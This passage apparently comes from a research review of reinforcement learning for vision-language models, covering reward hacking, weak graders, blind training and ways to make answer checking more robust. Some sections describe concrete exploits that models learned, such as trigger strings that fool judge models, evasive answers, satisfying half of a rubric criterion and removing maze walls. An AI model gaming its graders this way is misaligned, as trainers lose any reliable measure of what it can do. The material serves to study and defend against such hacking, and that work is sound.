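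Accepting near misses can also trigger reward hacking. When the grader accepted sums close to the right value, almost every wrong answer earned reward by about step 50, and accuracy stopped improving. Egashira and colleagues also found that accuracy could collapse when the grader accepted errors on only one side of the right value, whereas accepting errors on both sides, which allows strictly more wrong answers, led only to a plateau. A one-sided tolerance probably teaches the model to aim for that side instead of the right value. Anyone who grades chart readings or measurements with a tolerance should therefore check that accepted answers are still getting closer to the true value.

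Models used as judges can be triggered to accept wrong responses, even when nobody planted the triggers. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, single symbols and generic openers led Llama-3-70B to accept wrong responses 80.6% of the time on average, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o. In a training run against a judge with this weakness, 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:". Against another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty outputs.

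A judge can also work well for a long time before the model learns to exploit it. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared the reward from several graders with verdicts from GPT-4o on 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. The reward from a 1.5-billion-parameter judge fine-tuned for grading stayed close to GPT-4o's verdicts for about 450 training iterations, then diverged sharply. The rule-based grader and the same judge without fine-tuning showed no such divergence.

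The GLM-V Team saw similar cases in vision-language training. The answer "correct number between 0 and 10" in the table appeared in its pilot runs after more than 500 iterations. Asked about a speed in a relativity problem, the model answered "a velocity very close to the speed of light". Both answers are true but avoid the question, so a judge that looks for contradictions with the reference will find none.

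The GLM-V Team also found that weak graders can harm a model's performance in subjects whose own graders are good. They trained on several kinds of question together, with a carefully tuned grader for science and mathematics and poorer ones for other image questions. The model learned to fool the grader for questions with several images. After step 150, the science and mathematics reward stopped growing, and scores on three related benchmarks dropped sharply. The team conclude that any weak grader can derail the whole run. However, two graders were weak in this run, so it doesn't show whether one would be enough, or how weak a grader has to be.

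A judge that sees the output directly can still be satisfied without a correct solution. In *Wan-R1*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to generate videos of a ball moving through a maze, and used the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL to judge whether each video solved the maze. The generator learned to show the ball moving smoothly along wrong paths, and the judge gave these videos high scores. The team replaced the judge with a program that tracks the ball and compares its path with the solution. They also added a reward for keeping the maze intact, because the generator could otherwise raise its score by removing walls.

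Breaking the judgement into a list of criteria, called a rubric, doesn't solve the problem either. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the company Scale trained models on medical and scientific questions and checked the rewards with three stronger judges. The models learned to satisfy half of a two-part criterion, or to hint at something that the weak judge counted as stated. According to Gupta and Joshi, the share of newly credited criteria that the stronger judges rejected grew from 39% to 65% under a weak medical judge. That share did not grow under a stronger training judge. But judges that compared whole responses without a rubric still preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts, so the rubric had left out things that mattered.

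### Gains from random rewards

Rewards that carry no information can improve a model, which is odd if grader mistakes can ruin training. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a text model, with rewards assigned at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for rewards based on the true answers. Someone who saw only the 29.1-point gain would probably have credited all of it to the labels.

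Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under random rewards, and most of the Qwen gain disappeared on problems from a 2025 competition. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to clipping, which favors tokens that are already likely. Qwen2.5-Math often works through problems by writing something like computer code and gets better results when it does. Clipping could make it do this more often even when the rewards are random.

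Later work disputes both parts of that account. Chen and colleagues found no useful signal in clipping and saw gains in models outside the Qwen family. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, although the model almost never wrote code before or after training. Code-like reasoning can't explain those gains, though it may explain the original result.

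Another possibility is that Qwen2.5-Math had already seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi report that, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore trained it on newly generated arithmetic problems. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random rewards made training unstable and inverted rewards made performance collapse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the supposed recall to particular layers of the network. But it selects its examples by counting questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of the conclusion.

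*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) isolates the role of the starting model. Two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of pre-training and the other from after some further training, were trained on the same stored responses and random rewards. The outcomes still differed, and the number of right answers that happened to earn reward can't explain why, since it was the same for both. Prompts made entirely of random tokens produced little improvement, so improvement also seems to require some cue about the task in the prompt.

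The mechanism is still unsettled, but a run with random rewards and the same questions and settings shows how much of a gain depends on the labels. It complements blind training, which tests for dependence on the images.

### Reward hacking in Qwen3-VL

The most detailed study of reward hacking in vision-language models is by Yao and colleagues (July 2026). They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters to decide whether to answer or refuse a question about an image. They first fine-tuned each model on worked examples, then trained it with GRPO, using eight rollouts per question and responses of at most 256 tokens. The main training set had 415 benign and 234 risky questions, and a second version added 260 ambiguous ones.

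The study compares three rewards. R1, which the paper calls "outcome-only", scores the decision to refuse or answer. R2 uses smaller scores for the decision and adds points for words shared with a reference response.

| Question | R1: refuse / answer | R2: refuse / answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3 / −3 | +2 / −2.5 |
| Benign | −1.5 / +1.5 | −1.5 / +1 |
| Ambiguous | +2 / +0.5 | −0.2 / +0.5 |

If c is the share of the reference's words that appear in the response and b is the R2 score from the table, then

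R2 = 0.5b + 3√c + small adjustments

R3 also rewards visual evidence. For the safety questions, it adds points for mentioning items on a prepared list of what the image contains and subtracts points for words found in neither the list nor the reference. All three rewards subtract 0.01 per word, penalise repetition and add 0.1 for responses longer than five words.

A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then judged the results. It saw the image, the question, the risk label and the reference, and decided whether each response was hacking. The paper reports two rates, where r is the training reward:

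hacking rate = P(judged as hacking)

newly rewarded failure rate = P(judged as hacking | r(trained model's response) > r(starting model's response))

The table gives the hacking rates. R3 here is the version with keyword matching.

| Parameters | R1 | R2 | R2, with ambiguous questions | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 30.6% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 19.9% | 20.0% |
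| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 19.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 15.8% | 14.1% |

With ambiguous questions, R1 led to a hacking rate of 39.3% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 48.1% for the smallest. The abstract attributes the 48.1% to outcome-only rewards, but R1 is not an outcome reward in the usual sense, because it never compares the content of an answer with a reference. On a benign question, any response without a refusal phrase gets the full 1.5 points. Because of the length penalty, an uninformative six-word reply scores 1.54 overall, while a helpful 100-word answer scores 0.60.

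R1 also favors refusal when the model is unsure whether a question is risky or benign. Refusing has the higher expected reward once the chance of risk is above one third. On the main training set, always refusing would get an average reward of only 0.12 per question, compared with 2.04 for always making the right decision. Adding the ambiguous questions raises the average for always refusing to 0.72. On those questions, R1 gives its highest reward to refusal, but the reference responses answer the question and add a safety note, so the evaluator may count refusal as hacking.

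R2 is closer to an ordinary correct-answer reward, and its hacking rates are much lower at every size. But it still measures shared words, and the square root raises the score for partial matches, so a response with a quarter of the reference's words gets half of the points for content. None of these rates should be used to estimate the hacking rate under exact matching of a letter or number.

The newly rewarded failure rate counts failures whose reward rose during training, even if the starting model's response had also failed. If a useless reply of 40 words becomes a useless reply of 10, the reward goes up and the response counts as a newly rewarded failure. In several settings this rate was higher than the overall hacking rate, from which Yao and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning actively creates failures, but the comparison doesn't establish that. A direct test would count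 the questions on which the starting model's response passed and the trained model's failed.

Their other measure, the evaluator's 0 to 10 scores for responses from the starting and trained models, supports the claim better. Under R1, the average score fell by 0.98 points for the smallest model and 0.64 for the largest, and 54.9% of the largest model's responses got worse. Under R2, the average rose at every size, though between 26% and 42% of responses still got worse. Training on R1 therefore harmed these models, regardless of what share of the failures was new.

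The effect of model size is harder to interpret. The evaluator's instructions count a generic or needlessly cautious response as hacking, and a small model may give one because it can't do better. The evaluator is also a model from the same family as the ones it judges, and another model wrote its references. The study reports no human check of the evaluator's verdicts. *Offline-Online Curriculum RL for Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) had ten experts review each of 500 responses per benchmark, and counted a response as hacking only if a majority agreed that its answer was right but its reasoning had clear errors or shortcuts. This definition is narrower, so the two studies' hacking rates are not comparable.

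Yao and colleagues compared algorithms using a deliberately bad reward that did not depend on the question. One exact refusal sentence earned +5, a response with only "sorry" or "cannot" earned +1, and nearly everything else earned −1. Across model sizes, the hacking rate was 48% to 53% for GRPO and 67% to 68% for RLOO. DAPO's rate fell from 67.2% for the 2-billion-parameter model to 48.5% at 4 billion and 45.5% at 8 billion. They recommend GRPO as the safest choice when the reward is unreliable.

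That advice goes beyond the evidence. There was nothing useful to learn from the reward, so an algorithm that learned it more slowly looked safer, and GRPO's reward rose the slowest. If one of eight rollouts finds the +5 sentence and the rest earn −1, that rollout's advantage is 2.65 under GRPO and 6 under RLOO. The algorithms may therefore have differed mainly in how fast they learned, and learning slowly would be a drawback with a good reward. The paper also credits DAPO's separate clipping limits, but the settings it lists for DAPO have a single limit of 0.2.

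The evidence on visual rewards has a similar problem. With keyword matching, R3 had a higher hacking rate than R2 at all four sizes, by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points. The test set had 320 questions, so each difference is only about 7 to 11 responses, though the consistent direction is some evidence of a real effect. On chart questions, Yao and colleagues instead had Qwen3-VL-235B judge whether each response was grounded in the image, and the hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that whether visual evidence helps depends on how reliable the check is.

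This is plausible, since a model can easily list objects without using them, but the comparison changed both the task and the checker. It also used the study's evaluator as the training judge, so the model may partly have learned to produce what that evaluator scores highly. Running both checkers on the same chart questions, and having people or an unrelated model judge the results, would settle the question.

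### Testing a grader before training

The easiest test doesn't require a model. The trainer gives the grader the same response to every question and records the average reward. Good responses to try are an empty string, a single letter, a refusal, a list of all the options, a box around the whole image and "a correct number between 0 and 10". No fixed response should score well above chance, and one that earns more than the model's real attempts at the task is a shortcut the model will probably learn during training. If the reward has several parts, the trainer should also compare short and long versions of the same answer. That comparison would have exposed the length penalty in R1.

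To find false negatives, the trainer rewrites reference answers in equivalent forms, using units, fractions, words or different spacing, and counts how many the grader rejects. The GLM-V Team recommends writing unit tests for each subject, based on the kinds of answers that subject produces, and revising the grader until it passes them. These tests should include answers just inside and just outside a numerical tolerance, and correct answers in the wrong format.

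The next step is to run the grader on a sample of the model's own responses and check the grades by hand. Accepted and rejected responses need separate samples, because overall accuracy can be high even when the grader makes many mistakes in one group. In one comparison in Gupta and Joshi's survey, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the trained model worse than it was at the start, while those with 92% or more improved it. But high accuracy doesn't guarantee better training. One grader was far more accurate than the usual rules in a static test but added only 0.8 points when used as a reward. Detecting rare mistakes requires a fairly large sample. Finding no false positives among 300 wrong responses only suggests that the rate is below about 1%, and a trigger can be much rarer than that.

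The best test of an expensive judge is a pilot training run against it, because a model in training searches for triggers far more thoroughly than a person can. At regular checkpoints, a different grader or a person marks a fresh sample, and the trainer compares this score with the training reward. If the reward rises and the independent score doesn't, the responses on which they disagree most usually show why. A short pilot can miss these failures. The near-miss tolerance failed within about 50 steps, but the fine-tuned judge failed only after about 450, and the GLM-V hacks appeared only after 500.

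A judge retrained to fix known weaknesses can still have others. Gupta and Joshi describe how retraining a judge on the tokens that had fooled it cut false positives during training from an average of 655 per run to 42, and none of the runs collapsed. But a new search found tokens that fooled the retrained judges between 9% and 31% of the time. A judge's error rate can also change as the model being trained improves. One judge without a reference answer detected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend reporting both false positives and false negatives on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

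## Testing whether training taught the model to use the image

Even when the grader and answer options are sound, a model whose score on image questions rises after training may use the image to answer without having learned its new skill from images. Suppose a question shows a right triangle with short sides of 6 and 8 and asks for the longest side. Before training, the model reads both numbers correctly but adds them. Practice on geometry questions with blank pictures could teach it to square the sides, add the squares and take the square root. It would then need the picture to get the side lengths and answer 10, but it would have learned the method from text alone.

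A trainer can find out whether a model uses images by removing them at test time and measuring how far accuracy falls. To find out whether the model learned from images, the trainer repeats the training run with the images removed or blanked out, then tests the resulting model with real images. This is called blind training, and the improvement it produces is the blind gain. Blind training requires an extra training run, while the first test requires only an extra evaluation.

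### Removing the images at test time

The benchmark *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model, on 522 visual tasks with and without the images and videos. The model scored 53.6% with them and 6.6% without. In three blind attempts at each task, it passed 67 tasks at least once, mostly by guessing right on questions with two possible answers, but passed only four every time. In one case it correctly said, without the video, that a puck had passed on a player's left, but got this wrong in all three attempts with the video. GPT-6 Astra clearly uses what it sees, but the test doesn't show how it learned to.

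Smaller drops are harder to interpret. In *Thinking with Deltas* (2026), for example, a model trained with GRPO fell only from 62.0% to 58.3% without its images. Part of any blind score on multiple-choice questions is luck, so Ye and colleagues subtract the expected score of a random guess before comparing. Their chance-corrected blind retention is

(a_blind − c) / (a_image − c)

a_image is accuracy with the image, a_blind is accuracy without it, and c is chance accuracy, which is the average of 1/k over questions with k options, or zero for open questions. The table applies this to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, before any reinforcement learning, on the multiple-choice questions in five benchmarks.

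| Benchmark | With image | Without image | Chance | Raw ratio | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 49.3% | 40.9% | 37.7% | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| MathVerse | 46.5% | 39.4% | 26.0% | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| MathVista | 72.5% | 51.2% | 33.2% | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| MMVP | 66.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| MMStar | 55.4% | 26.1% | 26.9% | 0.47 | −0.03 |

On BLINK, the model scores 11.6 points above chance with the image and 3.2 points above chance without it, so it keeps about a quarter of its above-chance performance when the image is removed. On MathVerse, it keeps 13.4 of 20.5 points, or about two thirds. A higher MathVerse score is therefore much weaker evidence than a higher BLINK score that a model has learned to use the image. The raw ratio doesn't show this difference because it doesn't subtract chance, so the two benchmarks look equally dependent on the image.

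The corrected figure becomes unreliable when a model barely beats chance with the image. InternVL3-9B beat chance by 2.6 points on multiple-choice questions from ViRL39K, and its retention was −2.44, with a 95% interval from about −18 to 6.5. Even the BLINK figure has an interval from 0.09 to 0.45. The result also depends on the chance level, c. On HallusionBench, which consists of yes/no questions, retention is 0.79 if c is set at zero and −0.26 if it is set at one half. Refusals can also distort the result, because a model that declines to answer without an image can score below chance. On their coordinate plots, Ye and colleagues saw refusals only when they removed the image, not when they replaced it with a grey canvas.

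Another test keeps the image and adds false text. *Supplementary Material for On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* describes questions paired with wrong captions, such as one that gives the wrong number of chairs. These captions substantially reduced the accuracy of five models trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on three general benchmarks, and a disclaimer about the caption restored only part of the loss. Unlike removing the image, which measures whether it contributes anything, this test measures whether the image outweighs the text. A trainer could blame reinforcement learning for the weakness only by showing that the drop is larger than in the model before training.

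### Removing the images from training

The clearest blind-training experiment is the geometry study by Ye and colleagues mentioned earlier, in which training with grey canvases produced about half the normal improvement. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B for 100 GRPO steps on 1,288 questions from Geometry3K, with the vision encoder frozen and a reward for correct answers only. The four versions of the training set differed only in what came with each question: the real image, a caption of it, no image, or a uniform grey canvas. They trained on each version three times. Before training, the model got 17.5% of the 601 test questions right with real images and 9.0% with grey canvases. The table shows the average gains in percentage points.

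| Training input | Gain, tested with real images | Share of the real-image gain | Gain, tested with grey canvases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | +23.8 | 100% | +1.9 |
| Captions | +17.1 | 72% | +2.4 |
| No image | +13.7 | 57% | +1.5 |
| Grey canvas | +12.5 | 52% | +1.4 |

The last column shows that all four models still needed images to show what they had learned. A trainer who ran only the test-time check on the model trained with real images would have seen accuracy fall from 41% to 11% and might have concluded that the model had learned everything from the images.

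At 7 billion parameters, the blind gain was larger. Training with real images raised the number of correct answers from 141 to 290, and training with grey canvases raised it to 257, so blind training recovered 78% of the gain. The 95% interval of 64% to 92% accounts only for the choice of test questions. There was one run of each kind, so the difference between the two model sizes could partly be due to variation between runs.

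Blind training shows how much the model could have learned without images. A recovery share of 78% does not mean that the normal run learned 78% of its skill from text, because a model that had images may have reached the same answers by another route. The share does limit what a benchmark gain can prove. On this test, a 7-billion-parameter model could gain 19 points with no visual information in its training, so a gain of that size is not evidence of visual learning.

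A model can learn geometry even when a grey canvas replaces the diagrams in training. It still has to produce an answer, so it invents a diagram and works through the problem. Sometimes it is right, either because the text happened to contain enough information or by luck. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* that some of the rewarded responses contain sound reasoning about a made-up figure. If sound reasoning earns reward even slightly more often than bad reasoning, GRPO reinforces it for the reasons given earlier.

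The researchers' own experiments on Geometry3K, with the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL models, support the main finding. They replaced the training images with blank ones or random images from the same dataset, or kept the images and removed the text. The 3-billion-parameter model improved on normal test questions in all three cases. Its accuracy rose from the first training steps with blank images, but fell slightly before rising with random ones. Averaged over several benchmarks, the smaller model did best when trained with the correct images, but the larger one did at least as well with random images as with correct ones.

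The most surprising result is that the model trained without text did no better than the models that never saw the right picture. Many geometry diagrams label the lengths and put a question mark at the unknown side, so this model could often have worked out the task from the picture. Zhang, Peng and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes poor use of visual information. The missing question may also explain part of the result, since a diagram with several unmarked quantities doesn't show which one to find.

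### Pairs of images that differ in one fact

A geometry score mixes reading the diagram with doing the mathematics. To separate them, Ye and colleagues use pairs of images with the same question, in which one changed fact gives each image a different right answer. The K8 plot and its twin, whose answers are −1 and 6, form such a pair. The measure is

paired accuracy = pairs with both answers correct / all pairs

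A model that always answers −1 scores 50% on the K8 pair by ordinary accuracy but zero by paired accuracy, which requires both answers to be correct. Any model that ignores the image and always gives its most likely answer also scores zero on paired accuracy, because it gives the same answer to both questions in a pair. Random guessing on four-option questions still gets both right one time in 16.

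In one set of 300 pairs, an arrow marks a point on a plot and the model reads its value. Paired accuracy started at 32.0% for the 3-billion-parameter model and rose by 14.3 points after geometry training with real images, 13.8 with grey canvases and 10.8 with no image. In a second set of 600 pairs, the question only names the point, so the model must find it first. The score started at 45.5%, then rose by 1.8 points after training with real images and fell by 2.8 after training with grey canvases. So the 24-point benchmark gain came with almost no improvement in finding things in a picture.

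The 7-billion-parameter model learned a little about finding points. Its paired accuracy rose by 3.5 percentage points with real images (95% interval 1.3 to 5.8). The rise of 1.2 percentage points with grey canvases is compatible with no change.

Longer training made the smaller model worse at finding the named points. Ye and colleagues trained it for 400 steps in two runs, with real images throughout. The table gives geometry accuracy and paired accuracy on the named points.

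| Step | Geometry, run 1 | Geometry, run 2 | Pairs, run 1 | Pairs, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| 100 | 43.1% | 42.8% | 47.7% | 46.5% |
| 200 | 48.3% | 49.6% | 45.0% | 44.7% |
| 300 | 46.4% | 44.9% | 44.0% | 40.0% |
| 400 | 43.6% | 45.3% | 40.7% | 41.3% |

By the end of training, the models were more than 25 points better at geometry than at the start, but more than 4 points worse at finding a named point. Ye and colleagues call this grounding corrosion. Someone who watched only the benchmark would have missed it. In the first run, geometry accuracy was nearly the same at steps 100 and 400, yet 137 of the 601 answers had switched between right and wrong.

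The cause is uncertain, because these runs differed from the 100-step ones in more than length. The vision encoder was trainable, the questions were unfiltered, and the reward depended partly on format. Geometry accuracy also fell after step 200, so part of the later drop in paired accuracy may be general damage from training too long on a small dataset. Paired accuracy was still within a point of its starting value at step 200, when geometry accuracy peaked, so using that checkpoint would have avoided most of the drop.

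The individual errors suggest another partial explanation. The three 100-step runs with grey canvases each failed between 45 and 51 pairs that the original model had solved. Forty answers were wrong in all three runs, and 39 of those were the same wrong answer each time. In 14 cases the models answered 1 when the right answer was −1. Geometry3K mostly asks for lengths and angles, which are rarely negative, so the training may have taught the models to avoid minus signs without making them worse at reading images. But this can't explain most of the shared errors, and models trained on real images made many of the same ones.

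### Physics problems that move from text into the picture

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SEEPHYS PRO*, ran blind training on a newer model and a different subject, physics. They wrote 1,000 problems in four versions each, keeping the physics and the answer the same. Level 1 describes everything in words. Level 2 moves the structure of the system, such as a circuit's layout, into a diagram. Level 3 also moves the labels and values into the diagram, and level 4 puts the whole problem, including the handwritten question, into a single image. On a subset of the problems, 100 high-school students scored 54% at level 1 and 56% at level 4, so the visual versions aren't harder for people. GPT-5.4's score fell from 67.4% to 53.0%.

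They trained Qwen3-VL-4B on about 8,000 separate physics questions that GPT-5-mini had judged to need their images, once with the real images and once with every image replaced by a black one. Both runs used a method closely related to GRPO, with four rollouts per question. They then tested both models with all images intact.

| | Before training | After normal training | After blind training |
|---|---|---|---|
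| Level 1, text only | 9.9% | 18.3% | 20.9% |
| Level 4, all in the image | 6.4% | 10.8% | 13.0% |
| Gap in points | 3.5 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Level 4 divided by level 1 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

The gap between text and image more than doubled, as Xiang and colleagues emphasise, but most of the increase reflects higher accuracy at both levels. Accuracy at level 1 nearly doubled, and if level 4 had improved by the same factor, the gap would have reached 6.5 points, which accounts for three of the four added points. The ratio of level 4 to level 1 accuracy fell only from 0.65 to 0.59. On a test of 800 problems, that drop amounts to about eight fewer right answers at level 4, which could easily be chance.

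The same problem affects their measure of progress, gap closure, which is the reduction in the gap divided by the original gap. It would be negative for any training that improved both levels in proportion, so the result for normal training, (3.5 − 7.5)/3.5 or −1.14, is not necessarily a large step backwards. The figures do support the more modest conclusion that real images did not help the model catch up on the visual versions, and that the model trained on them did no better at either level than the one trained on black images.

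Xiang and colleagues also report the blind gain divided by the normal gain, which is 1.31 at level 1 and 1.50 at level 4. This ratio compares two training runs. Ye and colleagues use the same symbol for a different measure, chance-corrected blind retention, which compares one model's scores with and without images.

Results on other benchmarks varied. On the mathematics benchmarks MathVerse and MMK12, blind training often recovered much of the normal gain and sometimes slightly exceeded it. On the physics benchmarks PhyX and OlympiadBench, training with real images was clearly better for Qwen3-VL-4B. These comparisons use the highest score each run reached, which favors runs whose scores fluctuate. Anyone repeating the experiment should decide in advance which training step to compare.

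### Shortcuts or real skill

A blind gain could mean that the model has learned shortcuts based on cues in the options, typical answers and templates that recur in the dataset. It could also mean that the model has become better at mathematics, at physics or at giving its answer in a readable form, none of which requires an image. Xiang and colleagues use both explanations. They attribute most of the improvement on their four levels to better choice of physical laws, better algebra and more reliable calculation, along with adaptation to common templates. When discussing the causes of blind gains, they cite shortcuts and incorrect credit assignment.

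Their main control was to delete some or all of the text during blind training. With a quarter of it gone, Qwen3-VL-4B still gained 26.6 points on MathVerse and 19.0 on MMK12. With all of it gone, leaving only black images, the gains were close to zero, so the gains came from the text. But the deletion doesn't separate the two readings, because it removes both the cues and the problems the model could have practised on.

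Deleting only the answer options is more informative. It noticeably reduced the blind gains of Qwen3-VL-4B in mathematics. This supports the shortcut explanation, because a model can practise algebra without a list of answers. However, part of the reduction could be because a model without options gets less reward to learn from. In physics, deleting the options, numbers or formulas sometimes reduced the gains, but no single deletion removed most of them.

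Learning the answer format explains some of the gain but not most of it. In the geometry study by Ye and colleagues, the original model gave a readable answer to 497 of the 601 test questions. On those, training with grey canvases added 10.1 points and training with real images added 20.0, so blind training still produced about half the gain. The other 104 questions contributed about a third of the blind gain. In the study by Xiang and colleagues, after the format reward had reached 90%, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained another 21.2 points on MMK12 with normal training and 19.1 with blind training. On MathVerse, it gained 9.6 points with normal training and 3.9 with blind training.

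Two results from Ye and colleagues suggest that the model gained real skill. The gain from grey-canvas training was 12.5 points with real test images but only 1.4 without them, whereas a gain from using a cue in the text should persist when the test image is grey. Blind training also raised paired accuracy on marked points by 13.8 points on a test where any fixed answer scores zero, so the model had become better at questions that nobody can answer without looking at the image. Its training may have taught it to work more carefully with the numbers it reads. Ye and colleagues attribute blind gains to answer strategies that don't use the image, which fits these results only if those strategies include ordinary calculation.

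Training on text alone can also improve performance on images. *Magistral* (2025) describes how Mistral used reinforcement learning on text-only problems to train models that could already take images. It reports gains of 5 points on MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions with images, and 12 points on a harder version in which the question is part of the picture. The training problems did not need images, so the models could not have learned from them to guess when an image was missing. The largest improvements were on science questions that need reasoning in text.

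Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, looked at whether reinforcement learning helps more with perception or with reasoning. To measure how much a model could gain from better perception, they gave it a stronger model's detailed description of the image and counted how many of its errors it then corrected. To measure how much it could gain from better reasoning, they had the stronger model answer from the weaker model's description. Across benchmarks, reinforcement learning helped less where more errors came from perception and more where more came from reasoning. GRPO, for example, raised Qwen3-VL-4B's score from 30.3% to 37.1% on a mathematics benchmark but only from 24.8% to 25.7% on a basic perception benchmark.

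This pattern would be expected if the training improves reasoning. Shortcuts could also explain it, because benchmarks that depend on reasoning may also be easier to answer from the text, as MathVerse is. Yang and colleagues also describe the pattern as a trend across benchmarks that can't be used to predict the result on any one of them.

In *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) try to measure the components separately. Their vision score counts questions that a model gets right with the real image and wrong with a black one. A second score, for connecting vision to reasoning, counts questions that the model gets right both from the image and from a written description of it. They compare three published families of models before and after reinforcement learning, where each "before" model had already been trained on worked examples.

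| Model family | Vision, before and after | Vision to reasoning, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMMReasoner | 47 → 42 | 55 → 61 |
| MMR1 | 44 → 50 | 46 → 54 |
| Revisual | 40 → 35 | 56 → 59 |

The second score rose in every family, while the vision score fell in two of the three. The vision score can fall without any loss of vision, because fewer of a model's right answers count as visual if it gets better at answering without the image. Lucky guesses also raise the score. On four-option questions, a model that guesses afresh each time would be right with the image and wrong without it about 19% of the time.

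Li and colleagues also found that freezing the model's early layers, which handle simple visual processing, did not reduce the gains in reasoning. They conclude that the gains depend on the later layers. The evidence for this is weak, because freezing the last third of the layers left the reasoning score unchanged at 34 and lowered the vision-to-reasoning score only from 29 to 27. The vision-to-reasoning score before training was 21.

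Both readings can be true, and how much each explains depends on the questions. Gains without the image on multiple-choice mathematics probably come in good part from cues in the text, while those on open geometry questions look more like better calculation. Neither kind of gain would show that the model had become better at perceiving images.

### Where real images made the difference

Some training does teach a model to use the image. When Ye and colleagues trained on coordinate plots with text that gave no clues to the answer, training with the real images produced a large gain, while training with grey canvases produced almost none. Because the blind control can show either a gain or almost none, it is a useful test of a training set.

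Supervised training gives an even sharper contrast. *Lost in the Grid* (2026) compares two models trained to report positions on a grid, one from images and the other from the same boards written as text. Both scored 100% on the kind of input they had trained on, but the text-trained model scored only 20.8% when given images. Both had learned the same answer format and coordinate system, so the difference came from the training images. But every training example included the exact answer to a question about perception, whereas an outcome reward on a geometry problem covers perception and calculation together.

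A model can also be trained with images and not learn to use them. *Is Visual Prompting All You Need?* (2026) applied GRPO to two newer models, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL Thinking models, on spatial reasoning tasks. With plain images, the smaller model went from 1.4% to 0.8% and the larger from 0.2% to 0.4%. With text symbols added to the images, they rose from 1.4% to 5.2% and from 1.2% to 5.8%. The smaller model started at 1.4% in both cases, so a shortage of correct answers to reward doesn't explain why it failed to improve on plain images. The symbols seem to have put the relevant information in a form the model could learn to use.

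What the model learned before reinforcement learning may also matter. *What MLLMs Learn about When They Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) compared accuracy on diagrams with accuracy on written descriptions containing the same information. When a model had first learned to reason from good worked examples in text, reinforcement learning with images mainly improved its perception. Without that preparation, it modestly improved both perception and reasoning. A model that already calculates well has less to gain from practice on the text, so correcting its remaining errors, and earning the reward for doing so, depends more on reading the diagram. Such preparation doesn't guarantee this result, since all three of Li and colleagues' model families had also learned from worked examples first, and their vision scores were mixed.

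## Changing the questions and the marking so that guessing earns less

If a model guesses or learns mostly from the text, a trainer can leave GRPO as it is and change the questions or how answers are marked. The simplest change is to delete the answer options. A model that can't solve a problem then has almost no chance of earning the reward.

Wang, Xu and colleagues tried both formats on Geometry3K. Training on multiple-choice questions raised accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, and training on open questions raised it by 12.0. They don't say in which format they tested each model, which matters because the two formats measure progress on different scales. If a model can solve a share a of the problems and guesses among four options on the rest, then

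multiple-choice accuracy = a + (1 − a)/4

Learning to solve 12 more problems in every 100 raises the multiple-choice score by only 9 points, because the model was already getting three of those 12 right by luck. If each model was tested in the format it was trained on, this effect alone could explain 3.0 points of the 6.4-point difference between their gains. The evidence for open questions would be strongest if both models were tested on multiple choice, because the model trained on open questions would then have done better in a format it wasn't trained on.

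Deleting the options also works for only some questions. "Which of the following statements are true?", for example, can't be answered without them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, found that only 44.1% of the questions they checked in MMMU, and 48.9% of those in the text benchmark MMLU-Pro, had a single clear answer without the options.

### Rewriting questions so that a program can still check them

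Liu, Li and colleagues therefore built ReVeL, short for "Rewrite and Verify by LLM", which rewrites multiple-choice questions according to the kind of answer they need. A rule first picks out questions with numerical answers. A language model then sorts the others into three kinds, and a separate prompt rewrites each kind. The last column of the table gives the share of each kind across four benchmarks.

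| Kind | Example of a rewritten question | How the grader checks it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Give a refrigerator's efficiency and its power in kilowatts, as two numbers | Match the numbers | 3–40% |
| Keyword | Name the maker of the vehicle in the picture | Match a list such as "BMW", "BMW AG" and "Bayerische Motoren Werke" | 7–56% |
| Option by option | Mark each of five statements about a car's behaviour true or false | Match the whole list | 13–50% |
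| Open | Name the professional position Goya held when he made this work | Ask a language model | 4–28% |

Rules can thus check 72% to 96% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Liu, Li and colleagues tested this mixed grader on 600 responses against a language model that marked everything. The mixed grader was right 98.5% of the time and the language model 97.3%. The mixed grader also accepted fewer wrong answers, 0.3% against 2.0%. But on MMMU it rejected 6.8% of the right answers, while the language model rejected none. Many of the remaining errors came from answers that can be written in several valid ways, such as a range with a tilde, a dash or the word "to".

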